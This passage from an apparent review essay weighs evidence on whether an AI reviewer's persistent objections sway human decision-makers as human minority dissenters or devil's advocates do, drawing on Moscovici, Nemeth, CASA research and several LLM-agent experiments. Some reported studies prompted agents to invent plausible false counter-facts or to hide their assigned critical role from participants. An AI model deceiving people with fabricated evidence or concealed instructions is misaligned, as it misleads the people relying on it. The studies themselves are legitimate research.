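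The lone dissenters' average rating moved toward the majority, from −25 to 0, and five of the ten changed sides. Confederates in the classic experiments followed instructions never to give way. Those experiments show what happens if a dissenter holds out, but not how often real dissenters do.

The lists of arguments give Nemeth mixed support. People who had faced dissent listed more arguments overall, but they did not list reliably more against their own view of the language question, and their lists were no more balanced. On marriage, which nobody had discussed, they did list more arguments against their own view, but again their lists were no more balanced. Smith suggests, and may be right, that people who have just argued about something are busy defending their position and are freer to think broadly once the topic changes. The lists are a rough measure, though, because the students wrote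 at the same table, and when one stopped, the others soon did too.

Other experiments with live groups are more favourable. De Dreu and Beersma describe one by Gruenfeld, Thomas-Hunt and Kim (1998), in which majority members who faced dissent recognised more alternatives and trade-offs. This happened even when the dissenters would never receive what the majority members wrote, so the majority members weren't just adjusting their arguments to persuade them. Van Dyne and Saavedra (1996) followed real work groups over time and secretly told some members to dissent. Groups with a dissenter produced more creative ideas than groups without one. The dissenters found the role stressful, but their colleagues rated them fairly well.

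A dissenter's influence may also depend on which side they argue for. *Majority and minority influence*, a Purdue University dissertation, studied six-person mock juries that split four to two over a civil lawsuit. Verdicts and individual views moved towards the side that thought the defendant was not liable, whether that side was the majority or the minority. Similarly, dissenters in Nemeth's murder juries were far more successful when they argued for acquittal.

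### Teams at work

De Dreu and West (2000) looked for the effect in companies. They asked members of 21 self-managed teams at a Dutch parcel service how much dissent there was and how far everyone took part in decisions. The teams' coaches reported which new methods or services each team had introduced. A second study covered 28 teams from various organisations, with supervisors rating innovation. In both studies, teams with more dissent innovated more, but mainly when members had a large share in decisions. De Dreu and West argue that dissent produces original ideas, but a team still has to examine these together and turn the good ones into something usable.

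These studies measured dissent instead of creating it, so the teams that innovated may have had more to disagree about. The condition still matters for AI oversight, because if one executive receives a system's objections and decides alone, nobody else can develop the ideas those objections prompt. A committee that discusses the objections is closer to the teams in which dissent was associated with innovation.

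De Dreu and Beersma also expect dissenters who defend the status quo to have more influence than those who want change, because people tend to prefer the way things are. An AI reviewer that opposes a purchase is defending the status quo, unlike one that urges a reluctant committee to buy. Tests that only ask an AI to object to new projects could therefore make its influence look greater than it generally is.

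They also warn that researchers have concentrated on originality and innovation and paid less attention to whether dissent damages trust and satisfaction in a team. A permanent dissenter could do more of this damage than one who dissents only briefly.

Like Moscovici's and Nemeth's experiments, the later ones did not give the listener authority over the dissenter. The nearest evidence comes from research on leaders, which De Dreu and Beersma summarise. Peterson (1997) found that teams worked better when their leader was open to dissent, and Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that successful top management teams encouraged more dissent in private meetings. Neither result shows that a subordinate's persistence changed what a leader thought, so applying even the best-supported human findings to an AI oversight system requires extrapolation.

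The experiments also date from before psychologists commonly preregistered their studies, committing to a hypothesis and an analysis before collecting data. The lack of preregistration is a particular problem for theories that explain conflicting results by adding conditions, since a researcher who can choose the condition after seeing the results can explain almost anything. With that reservation, the main claims stand roughly as follows, from the firmest to the most doubtful.

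| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| Minorities influence related opinions more than they win open agreement | Firm on average, but many single experiments find no effect |
| Dissent keeps a group from becoming more extreme | Fairly firm, from a small number of studies of real discussion |
| Hearing a minority helps people find better or more original solutions | Good evidence from puzzles and memory tests; mixed when people argue about the issue itself |
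| Dissent helps teams innovate | Depends on members sharing in decisions; the evidence is correlational |
| People think harder about a minority's message than a majority's | Depends on their interests, their earlier views and how much the issue matters to them |
| Majorities narrow people's thinking | Disputed: Nemeth found it several times, Martin and Hewstone did not |
| Majorities produce only surface agreement | Doubtful: they matched minorities on indirect measures |
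| Minorities change what people see | Very doubtful: attention explains the afterimages better |

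## The view that a consistent AI dissenter acts like a human one

In Nemeth's memory experiments, being told that someone disagreed was enough to improve people's recall. An AI reviewer that objects at three meetings, giving reasons each time, gives people much more to respond to. Moscovici's theory also depends on what people infer from a dissenter's behaviour, and software can behave consistently. It may do so more reliably than people, since half of the lone dissenters in Smith's discussion groups changed sides after about seven minutes. On this view, a consistent AI dissenter should prompt the same rethinking as a consistent human one.

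The argument's weak point is that Nemeth's participants thought the dissenter was a person. The argument therefore also needs the premise that people respond socially to machines they know to be machines. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, communication researchers at Stanford, defended that premise in the 1990s.

### Computers as social actors

Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, describe people's dealings with computers and television as "fundamentally social and natural" and say that thinking about this tendency does not make it go away. Bouter and Saunders (2025), in *When AI Says No*, recount one of the experiments behind this claim. People who had used a computer rated its performance higher when they answered on that computer than when they answered on another machine or on paper, as if they were being polite to it.

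Nass and colleagues found other effects of this kind, which *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises. People applied gender stereotypes to computers that gave gender cues and favoured a computer on their own team, even while denying that computers deserve social treatment. If the response is that automatic, a committee member who insists that the reviewer is only software might still respond to its persistence.

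However, the effect may not last. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the original study and found that people no longer treated desktop computers socially. Heyselaar suggests that the "computers are social actors" (CASA) theory may hold only for new technology. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that the effect is absent in adults under 30 but present in older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51, and attributes this to familiarity.

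*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the effect should still apply to chatbots, because they are new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. This is plausible, but the company is buying a permanent AI reviewer, and if the effect depends on novelty, a committee would respond to the reviewer less as the members got used to it.

Being polite is also very different from changing one's mind. Experiments that replaced Asch's confederates with robots come closer to testing for a change of mind, but their results conflict. According to *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), Brandstetter and colleagues found no significant conformity to robots, while Salomons and colleagues did find it. Vollmer and colleagues found that children conformed and adults tended to resist. All three teams studied groups of robots that agreed with one another,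 so they tested majority influence.

### One dissenter among three agents

*Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026) comes closest to testing the view directly. It reports the experiment mentioned earlier, with 127 people from Britain and the United States and three AI agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In a group chat, each person discussed one factual statement, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", and one matter of preference or values, such as whether customers must always tip in restaurants. Participants rated their opinion from −50 to 50 and their confidence from 0 to 100, before the chat and after each of four rounds.

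For 41 participants, all three agents opposed the participant's initial view. For 43, one agent opposed it in every round while the other two supported it. For the remaining 43, the chat began the same way, but one supporter joined the dissenter in the third round and the other in the fourth. The second, lone-dissenter condition resembles Moscovici's experiments because the participant belongs to a majority that faces a consistent minority.

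Opinions on matters of value changed little, and by about the same amount in every condition. The table shows the results for factual statements after the fourth round.

| | Three opponents | Lone dissenter | Spreading dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change of opinion in either direction | 39.5 | 28.5 | 24.2 |
| Average net move towards the opposing side | 16.2 | 13.7 | 8.4 |
| Switched sides at least once | 46.3% | 25.6% | 37.2% |
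| Moved only towards the opposing side | 24.4% | 32.6% | 18.6% |
| Self-reported conversion | 4.66 | 4.87 | 4.65 |
| Average rise in confidence | 22.4 | 14.2 | 28.0 |

Three opponents moved opinions further than a lone dissenter did, by three quarters of a standard deviation (g = 0.75). But this figure counts movement in either direction, and some people moved away from the agents' position. The conditions did not differ reliably in net movement towards the opposing side, the share of people who switched sides, or self-reported conversion (how far people felt their real beliefs had changed).

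Lee and Lee nevertheless write in their abstract that minority dissent "showed potential for delayed but deeper attitude shifts", which goes beyond their results. They point out that more people moved steadily towards the lone dissenter than towards three opponents, but only by 14 out of 43 to 10 out of 41. They also cite written comments from participants. One wondered "why does it keep disagreeing?" and double-checked the facts, as Moscovici would predict. Others took vague or repetitive disagreement for stubbornness. These comments show that an AI dissenter can make somebody check the facts, but not how often it does.

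The round-by-round figures are stronger evidence against the view. On factual statements, people facing a lone dissenter had moved 11.8 points towards it after one round, 13.0 after two and 13.7 after both three and four. Nemeth describes human minorities as having little influence at first and more later, but here about 86% of the movement came in the first round, before the dissenter could show any consistency.

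Even the 13.7 points may be too high. People in the spreading-dissent and lone-dissenter conditions got the same treatment for the first two rounds, but by the end of them the spreading-dissent group had moved 0.3 points away from the dissenter and the lone-dissenter group 13.0 points towards it. This gap is most likely due to chance, and pooling the two groups halves the apparent effect, to about 6 points. The study also had no group that rated the statements five times without any agents, so some of the movement might have happened anyway.

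Lee and Lee's workshop paper on the same experiment reports that opinions changed least with a lone dissenter. The full results show slightly less change when dissent spread, but the difference is not reliable.

Lee and Lee also write that participants trusted the minority agent more than the majority agents. They based this claim on ratings that averaged the dissenter with the two agents that took the participant's side. When they separated the ratings, the dissenter scored slightly lower than those two agents, but the difference was not reliable. Participants may simply have liked having agents agree with them. However, the workshop paper reports that some participants dismissed the supporters as "yes-men" and considered the dissenter more independent.

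It is also unclear whether moving towards the dissenter helped people, because Lee and Lee measured how far opinions moved, not whether they became more accurate. They prompted any agent opposing a true statement to invent a plausible counter-fact, so people who started with the right answer faced a dissenter using false evidence.

The experiment had no human dissenters to compare with the AI one, so it cannot show that the two act alike. It also ended after half an hour, without a delayed test or a question on a related topic. Human minorities have the most influence on these measures. An AI dissenter might too, but nobody has tested this.

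### Freeing people from a majority

AI dissent seems able to reduce people's conformity to a human majority. *Advocatus DiaBOTli* (Ballot, 2024), a master's thesis at Utrecht University, describes a preregistered online experiment in which 94 people faced a majority of confederates. A software agent either agreed with the majority or dissented from it. People conformed less when the agent dissented, and the effect was medium-sized.

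Breaking unanimity is different from persuading anyone. Suppose one member of the investment committee privately doubts the sales forecast but keeps quiet because the other four seem sure. When the AI reviewer objects, she speaks up, though her opinion of the purchase hasn't changed. The reviewer only had to end the appearance of unanimity, which it could do even if she thought its arguments were weak. To persuade the finance director, who believes the forecast, it would have to give him a reason to doubt it.

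Experiments also measure the two effects differently. In a conformity study, the dissenter succeeds when participants stop giving the majority's answer, and many may have known the right answer all along. Moscovici's dissenters succeeded only when people gave, or shifted towards, an answer they would not have reached alone.

Ballot similarly concludes that an AI agent's power to break majority influence seems not to depend on the task, while its power to exert minority influence might. AI dissent reduced conformity by much the same amount on social and analytical tasks, but it affected accuracy more on social ones. The reduction in conformity did not depend on people's attitudes to AI either. That fits the idea that a dissenter needs little credibility to break unanimity, though an experiment with 94 people could easily miss a difference.

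In an AI oversight system, this effect helps people who already have doubts, and they are often not the people in charge. Lee and colleagues had such people in mind when they tested AI counterarguments in groups with one junior member. The reviewer could still influence the finance director indirectly if its objection encourages two colleagues to voice their own. He would then face a human minority, and the findings on human minorities would apply without assuming that an AI dissenter acts like a human one.

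### Several agents against one person

If people respond to machines socially, the number of machines that disagree with them should matter even when the arguments stay the same. Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, tested this by having 94 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and opposed it on the other. Every participant heard the same arguments, either from a single agent or from several taking turns.

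When the agents disagreed with them, people who faced three moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale. Those who faced one moved 0.16 points away, a shift too small to distinguish from zero. Since the arguments were identical, the difference supports the premise that people respond to machines as a social group, but not the idea that one machine can change minds by objecting.

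Five agents did not reliably outdo one. Song and colleagues suggest that people resisted because so much disagreement made them feel the agents were threatening their freedom to choose.

People who faced several disagreeing agents felt more pressure to agree than people who faced one, and one participant compared the agents to "a high school clique". But they did not report learning more. Song and colleagues think this is because people assume that AI agents all draw on the same system or data, so their agreement is only repetition. A company that replaced its AI reviewer with five copies might therefore make the committee more compliant without making it think more.

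Other research casts doubt on this view. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* reviews earlier studies and concludes that machines reliably influence people as sources of information, especially on hard or rushed tasks, but exert social pressure only under some conditions. In tasks like Asch's, avatars and robots generally exerted that pressure only if they looked or acted human. Song's agents had names and cartoon faces and introduced themselves, which may explain why people felt pressured. If so, a reviewer that appears as comments in the margin of a board paper would exert very little social pressure.

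Song and colleagues studied only agents that agreed with one another and left the lone dissenter in a group to future work. A single agent in a private conversation isn't a minority in Moscovici's sense, because no majority supports the person it contradicts.

Few of these studies compare AI with people directly, but in *Conforming to AI vs. humans* (Lee, Oh and Jeong, 2026), 354 people made a series of judgements after learning the opinions of either an AI or other humans. People who reported more social exclusion in their lives conformed less to the AI, but exclusion was not similarly related to conformity to humans. The researchers measured exclusion rather than inducing it, so something else about excluded people could explain the result. Still, if people conformed to AI just as they do to humans, exclusion should have been similarly related to both.

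### Agents that refuse to adapt

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied how persistent AI agents were, so their experiment is the closest thing to an AI version of Moscovici's comparison between consistent and inconsistent minorities. Groups of 24 players described the same abstract figure made of geometric pieces over 40 rounds. In each round, players were paired at random, wrote their descriptions separately, and then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were. Nobody knew whether a partner was human. The share of AI agents ranged from none to three quarters.

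With three agents in the group, the final descriptions were 8 per cent more alike than in an all-human group. They were 23 per cent less alike with eight agents and 14.5 per cent less alike with twelve. With eighteen agents, agreement was strong again, but the group settled on the kind of description the agents favoured. The prevailing descriptions used words such as "rabbit" and "sit" with three agents, and "triangle" and "square" with eighteen.

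The three agents seem to have conformed to the humans more than the reverse, although three is too few to be sure. So the AI agents in the smallest minority, left to themselves, did not behave like Moscovici's confederates.

Chen and colleagues then varied the prompt in groups with eight agents. When the prompt told the agents to stick to their own descriptions, the group's final agreement was 9.6 per cent weaker than with neutral agents, and the ratio of the agents' influence on the group's concepts to their influence on its vocabulary rose from 0.60 to 1.30. When the prompt told agents to adopt more of their partners' wording, agreement did not change reliably and the ratio fell to 0.34.

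Chen and colleagues take this to mean that persistent agents gain influence over ideas but reduce consensus. This resembles what Moscovici would expect of a stubborn minority, and it is the best evidence here that persistence by AI agents matters. But some of the increase in the ratio may come from agents contributing fewer words, which lowers the denominator. Chen and colleagues also conclude that the most influential agents adapt early and hold firm later, whereas Moscovici's confederates held firm from the start.

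After the game, people looked at nine of their past exchanges, guessed whether each partner was human or AI, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to adopt the partner's description. They were about half a point less willing when they thought the partner was AI (β = −0.463), even after controlling for how close the description was to their own and to the group's. They made the guess and the rating together, so they may have guessed that a partner was AI because they disliked the description. If the belief itself made them less willing, perhaps because they credit AI with less conviction, an AI dissenter starts at a disadvantage. The resistance disappeared in the group with eighteen agents, but that group had only six humans, whereas an AI reviewer on a committee is outnumbered by humans.

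Judging by the numbers of players in the analysis, Chen and colleagues seem to have run one group for each share of agents. Groups settle on different descriptions for many reasons, so another set of groups could give a different pattern. The game also had no right answer, and the players' only aim was to match each other. An agent that kept to its own wording was failing to cooperate, which is different from warning people they are about to make a mistake.

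### A test of Nemeth's claim

Opinion change, conformity and shared wording all concern whether people move towards the AI system's position. Nemeth claims that dissent helps people find ideas of their own, and Bouter and Saunders tested this with 22 people. Each wrote three endings for a short story, received either critical or approving feedback from Meta's language model LLaMA 3.1, and wrote three more. Three experts then ranked the 66 later endings by creativity.

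Endings written after critical feedback ranked higher on average, but the difference was not significant (one-sided p = 0.111). One expert's rankings showed a significant difference, but the other two experts' did not. With so few writers, even a fairly large effect could have gone undetected, so the result is not evidence for or against Nemeth's claim. People who received the critical feedback found the system somewhat harder to use.

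Even in a larger version of the study, better drafts would not show that writers had considered the story more broadly, because critical feedback can improve a draft just by pointing out its faults. The model also gave feedback only once, so it had no chance to be consistent. The prompt for the critical version used phrases such as "devil's advocate" and included an instruction to hide the assigned attitude, so the writers did not know that the model had been told to disagree.

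## The view that a machine built to object is a devil's advocate

Bouter and Saunders hid the model's role as a critic from their writers, but an investment committee would know that the company had bought its AI reviewer to look for problems. When the reviewer objects to a purchase for the third time, a member may reasonably think that it is there to object.

If a machine built to object is a devil's advocate, it is not comparable to Nemeth's dissenters. An AI oversight system objects because its designers built it to, whereas a director who speaks against a deal does so unasked. The system's dissent is therefore assigned, and Nemeth found that assigned dissent does not widen people's thinking as authentic dissent does. Product on Purpose's *Authentic Dissent* already applies this view to an AI tool that audits how a team handles disagreement. The tool must not present its own contrary view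 as authentic, and must recommend finding a real dissenter when the stakes are high. These instructions are based on Nemeth's research into human dissenters, so applying the result to machines is an inference.

### The same words from two kinds of dissenter

The original devil's advocate argued against candidates for sainthood, under a procedure the Catholic Church set up in 1587. Managers later adopted the idea, hoping to get the benefits of disagreement without the dislike that real dissenters attract. Nemeth had doubted for years that this would work, and describes two experiments on it in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

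In the first experiment, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight bands that ran from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Every participant favoured less than $150,000. The messages each participant read from the other three were scripted, and two of the three always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too, argued for high compensation as a sincere opinion, or argued for it because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments.

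Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Nemeth's team separated people's own ideas from paraphrases of the case or of other people's messages, and noted which side each thought favoured. People who had faced the sincere dissenter generally had the most ideas of their own, and they considered both sides. People who had faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending the position they already held. Companies use the technique to make people consider the drawbacks of their preferred option, but here it seems to have helped people convince themselves they were right. An AI reviewer with this effect would leave the committee more confident in a bad purchase than if it had raised no objections.

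The advocate may have failed because nobody knew what she really thought. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001) with groups that discussed a management problem over eight rounds. A confederate typed the same dissenting comments in every group. In one condition she was a sincere dissenter. In the other three she was a devil's advocate, and the group either did not know her real opinion, knew that she agreed with the majority, or knew that she believed what she was arguing. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could.

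Only the sincere dissenter led people to propose more solutions, and more creative ones. Knowing the advocate's real opinion made no difference on any measure. The most telling comparison is between the sincere dissenter and the advocate who believed her own case. Both held the same view and typed the same words, and the group knew this. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked the advocate to play the part.

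The script held the arguments constant, so weaker arguments cannot explain the advocate's failure. Nemeth attributes it mainly to a lack of visible courage and conviction, and adds that listeners see no point in trying to persuade someone who is acting. She gives the direction of the results but no sample sizes or effect sizes, so her account doesn't show how much sincerity matters. Both experiments also came from her own laboratory, and they could have missed a small benefit from the devil's advocate.

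One of Nemeth's examples seems to conflict with the second experiment. The Church abolished the office of devil's advocate in 1983, but when it considered making Mother Teresa a saint, it invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. Nemeth treats this as authentic dissent and suspects that it led to better scrutiny of the evidence, although the Church decided that his argument was irrelevant. Yet Hitchens believed his case and argued it on request, just like the advocate who had no effect. The difference may be that the Church asked Hitchens for an opinion he already had, while the experimenter gave the advocate a role to perform. If so, asking people to speak weakens their dissent only when they are also told which side to take.

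### What assigned dissent can still do

Nemeth's experiments isolate sincerity but put people in an artificial setting. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations, in groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option beforehand, and in others one disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. The researchers then looked at what information the groups sought.

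Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. In one experiment, real disagreement reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did, partly by affecting people's confidence. This supports Nemeth's findings with working adults and a different measure. But a member who really prefers another option may also bring different knowledge and better arguments, so the experiment does not show that sincerity alone made the difference. A devil's advocate may still help, though less than real disagreement does.

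Genuine dissent and a devil's advocate can also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), groups of three allocated money between two alternatives over several decisions. Escalation of commitment, the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or even put more into it, fell in groups whose members disagreed beforehand and that also used a devil's advocate. A company might therefore gain most from an AI reviewer when at least one committee member already has doubts, which fits Ballot's finding that a software dissenter can free people from a majority.

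Older research is more favourable to the technique because it compares having a devil's advocate with having none. This is an easier test than Nemeth's main comparison, which is with a sincere dissenter. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Schwenk, which found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not.

The measures also differ. A committee member who hears that a supplier's contract is about to expire can vote down a bad deal for that reason alone. Her judgement has improved, even though she has not looked for other problems or thought of a better deal. Assigned dissent may therefore still help by putting a good objection in front of people, although it loses most or all of the benefit that Nemeth cares about, so the claim that it loses the benefit of dissent is too strong.

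Human devil's advocates have a further weakness that machines might avoid. According to Business Standard's *Book Extract* on contrarian teams, they have little to gain from challenging the dominant view zealously and often fail to do so. They may also worry about whether the group will accept them. An AI reviewer has no colleagues to offend, and its designers can make it press every point. That advantage over a half-hearted human does not answer Nemeth, though, because her advocates argued exactly as hard as her sincere dissenters and still failed.

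### Language models in the role

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of a language model as devil's advocate. It used GPT-3.5, which is very weak by the standards of 2026. The researchers put 350 people into 120 groups, most with three members, to read profiles of criminal defendants and predict who would reoffend within two years. Members first answered alone. They then saw a prediction from a separate AI model, discussed the case and answered again, and the majority's answer counted as the group's. The researchers had trained the prediction model on skewed data, so that it did worse on Black defendants with few prior offences (48 per cent correct, against 66 per cent overall).

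In four of the five conditions, a language model joined the chat as a devil's advocate. It opposed either the AI prediction or the view most of the group had started with, and it either posted three short criticisms at the start or responded throughout the discussion.

Only the version that kept challenging the AI prediction reliably improved accuracy. The gain was small and only just significant (p = .047), and it was one of four comparisons with the control groups. The versions that challenged the group's own majority made no reliable difference, and these are the ones that resemble an AI oversight system, because they contested a human judgement. But only 17 groups had the version that kept challenging the majority, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

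Chiang and colleagues suggest that the model may have been less persuasive than an authentic dissenter, or that the challenge may have shaken people's confidence and made them less willing to talk. Nemeth's first experiment suggests a third explanation, that people may defend their own judgement against a devil's advocate but feel no need to defend a prediction that came from software. Chiang and colleagues' experiment had no sincere dissenter for comparison, so it cannot separate these explanations.

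The experimenters had told participants that the system was a devil's advocate, and it appeared in the chat as a red skull. Chiang and colleagues had hoped that a language model in this role would present "genuine opposing viewpoints", but their prompts fixed which view it had to oppose. In the interactive version, it challenged participants whenever their reasoning supported that view, so no argument could change its position. Some groups lost patience when it repeated itself, and one participant wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own".

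The groups that made the most accurate predictions also rated their own performance lowest, and they found their teammates' information less precise and less useful than the control groups did. A company that judged its AI reviewer by surveying the committee might therefore remove a system that was helping.

#### Objections to a design

Predictions about reoffending are right or wrong, which leaves little room for the new ideas that interest Nemeth. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) had 45 design students redesign a local government website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, some students reviewed their work unaided. Others followed written prompts about conflicts between the people who would use or run the site. The rest received eight objections from an agent running on GPT-4.1, each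 from the standpoint of someone with a stake in the site. The students knew an AI system had generated these objections, and Han and Martelaro had deliberately made its tone adversarial. The researchers had adapted the written prompts from the agent's instructions, so the students given prompts and those given objections worked from the same framework.

Students who faced the agent and students who followed the written prompts both reported reconsidering more than students who worked unaided, and both groups made more improvements to their designs. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from thinking about the conflicts, with or without an opponent. But students who faced the agent generated and discarded more ideas than those who followed the prompts. This is some evidence against the view that assigned dissent from a machine only makes people hold more firmly to their positions.

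It is still some way from Nemeth's result. An idea that answers an objection shows less breadth of thought than one unrelated to any objection, and a count of ideas does not separate the two. The students also had some control over their critic, since they could mark objections as useless and steer the second round. A finance director with a deal to defend may be less receptive than a student whom the experimenter has just asked to revise a draft.

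The success of the written prompts recalls a practice that Nemeth praises in an interview, Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. After an investment firm has decided which stock to buy, it requires someone to spend several days writing a case against the decision and then answer questions about it. Nemeth, although the best-known critic of devil's advocacy, calls the result "like a clone of authentic dissent". In her account, the exercise works because writing the case stimulates the writers' own thinking. If an AI system wrote the memo, the firm would get it quickly, but its staff would not have spent several days thinking through the case against the decision.

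#### Objecting when a group agrees too fast

The largest improvement comes from an experiment in which devil's advocacy was only one part of the intervention. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty post. Group members shared some information, but each also had some that the others lacked. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to pool what it knew to find the best one.

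In two thirds of the groups, OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the chat. It summarised the discussion when people were dealing with many facts, prompted members who had gone quiet, and suggested an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. It wrote to everyone in half of these groups and messaged each member privately in the other half. All three members chose the right candidate in 26 of 46 groups under each arrangement (56.5 per cent), against 15 of 46 without the system (32.6 per cent). The model could not see the candidates' ratings, so it could not have steered anyone towards the answer.

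No group received devil's advocacy alone, so how much it contributed to this is unknown. The other results are at least as consistent with an effect of the summaries and prompts. Groups that shared one facilitator revealed more private facts about the best candidate than groups without one (2.3 against 1.7). Groups in both arrangements also sent nearly 60 per cent more messages of agreement and more often voted unanimously. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, so anything that helped people agree could have raised the score.

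### When the machine speaks for a real dissenter

If the problem is that the dissent is assigned, an AI system might do better by passing on an objection that a group member really holds. Lee and colleagues tried this with 96 people in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus. The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bold one. Each group made one decision without AI and another with it.

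In half of the groups, a system running on GPT-4o posted a gentle counterargument after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send the system private objections, which it rephrased and posted as its own. Only the junior knew this, so the seniors could not tell a relayed objection from one the system had generated. The table shows how juniors rated the experience on a scale from 1 to 7.

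| Juniors' average rating | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI counterarguments and relayed objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Counterarguments alone made juniors more satisfied and less marginalised, but hardly changed their psychological safety, meaning how safe they felt about disagreeing. The table's first column averages all 24 juniors, so the slight fall it shows is not measured from these juniors' own starting point. An earlier paper, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), gives that starting point as 3.67, for what are almost certainly the same 12 counterargument groups. Compared with that figure, the juniors felt slightly safer, though chance could explain the difference.

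Relaying juniors' views through the system made things worse. Juniors had expected the system to get their views heard, but saw the seniors ignore those views. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. Another said the words carried less weight because they did not come from a person. The delay may also have contributed, since juniors had to wait for the system's next turn, and one complained that it was hard to make a point at the right time.

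The result counts against a simple version of the devil's advocate view. The relayed messages were based on a person's own objection, but this did no good because the seniors saw only a machine disagreeing. Listeners' beliefs about the source seem to matter more than where the objection came from. However, the experiment did not compare authentic and assigned AI dissent, since the two looked the same to the seniors and the juniors' opinions came partly from their instructions.

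The study also provides little evidence about the people in charge. The seniors' ratings barely changed between conditions, and the final decisions matched their preferences about 80 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues did not measure whether the seniors considered more options or thought more about the ones they had, although one called the AI's suggestion to look at another option "a positive direction".

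### A reviewer that nobody tells which side to take

Defenders of AI reviewers can reasonably reply that nobody calls an auditor a devil's advocate for reporting missing money, even when a company hired the auditor to look for it. The role requires the auditor to look and to speak up, but the conclusion depends on what the accounts show. An AI system that reviews every purchase and objects only when it finds a fault is in a similar position. Its dissent is not fully authentic, since its owners asked for its opinion and it may hold no beliefs. But its dissent is also not assigned in the way it was for Nemeth's devil's advocates, because nobody told the system to oppose a particular purchase.

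The difference shows up in what an objection tells the committee. Suppose that 40 per cent of the purchases that reach the committee are bad ones. A devil's advocate objects to them all, so after an objection the chance that a purchase is bad is still 40 per cent. Now suppose that a selective reviewer objects to 80 per cent of bad purchases and 20 per cent of sound ones. After it objects, the chance that the purchase is bad is

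(0.8 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73

If the machine raises no objection, the chance falls to about 14 per cent. Members would be wrong to dismiss its objection as "just its job", though they would not be wrong to dismiss a devil's advocate's objection that way.

Nemeth and colleagues' findings give the devil's advocate view some support, because the advocate who believed her own case had no more effect than the other advocates. If one request from an experimenter can cancel the effect of a sincere belief, buying a system to find faults might do the same. But the experimenter had told her which side to argue. Hitchens is a closer match for the selective reviewer, and Nemeth thought his dissent was valuable.

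The reply is weaker in practice than in principle, because a selective reviewer can easily turn into a devil's advocate. Almost any large purchase has some weakness, and a language model told to look for weaknesses will probably find one each time. Córdova and colleagues had a model score how useful an objection would be from 0 to 100 and let it intervene only above 70, yet most participants still received a devil's advocate message. The score also depended on how the group was talking, not on the merits of the candidates, so an objection showed only that the group was agreeing quickly. A company that wants its reviewer to count as more than a devil's advocate would have to record how often the reviewer objects and show the committee that record.

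Even a selective reviewer may not have the effect that Nemeth's dissenters had. The calculation gives members a reason to believe the objection, but the benefit Nemeth describes does not depend on the dissenter being right. A member could rationally respond to the 73 per cent figure by voting against the purchase without thinking any further.

None of these experiments tests the reply, because none compared an AI system that listeners believed had reached its own conclusion with one they knew was playing a part. Chiang's and Lee's systems were designed to oppose a view, Han and Martelaro's agent criticised every draft, and the lone dissenter in Lee and Lee's experiment argued the side its prompt assigned.

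Researchers could make that comparison by slightly adapting Nemeth's second experiment. Two sets of groups would read the same scripted objections to a management plan. Researchers would tell one set that the objections came from software that always argues the opposite case, and the other that they came from software that reviews every plan and objects to one in ten. A third set would face a sincere human dissenter, and a fourth would face no dissent. If a machine built to object can only be a devil's advocate, people who faced either kind of software should propose no more solutions than people who faced no dissent.

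## The view that people treat AI dissent as advice

A committee member may learn that the AI reviewer objects to one purchase in ten and that most of those purchases went badly. She may then not care whether its dissent is authentic, and may judge the objection as she would a weather forecast, by how often the source has been right. If most people respond this way, research on advice is a better guide to AI dissent than research on minority influence.

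The case for this view starts from the fact that one person and one tool do not form a group, so an executive alone with software does not go against a majority when she agrees with it. She can reasonably ask how good the tool's record is, what evidence it offers, and whether software tends to be good at this kind of question.

The two accounts make different predictions about the investment committee. The reviewer's second objection, about the two disappointing purchases, added evidence. Its third, about the firm turned down in the spring, showed that the reviewer was applying a principle but gave little information about the sales of the firm under consideration. Moscovici would expect the third objection to add to the pressure on the members, but members who treat it as advice should barely respond to it.

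The argument is stronger for an executive who decides alone than for a committee, since five people are a group whatever the software is.

### The judge-adviser experiment

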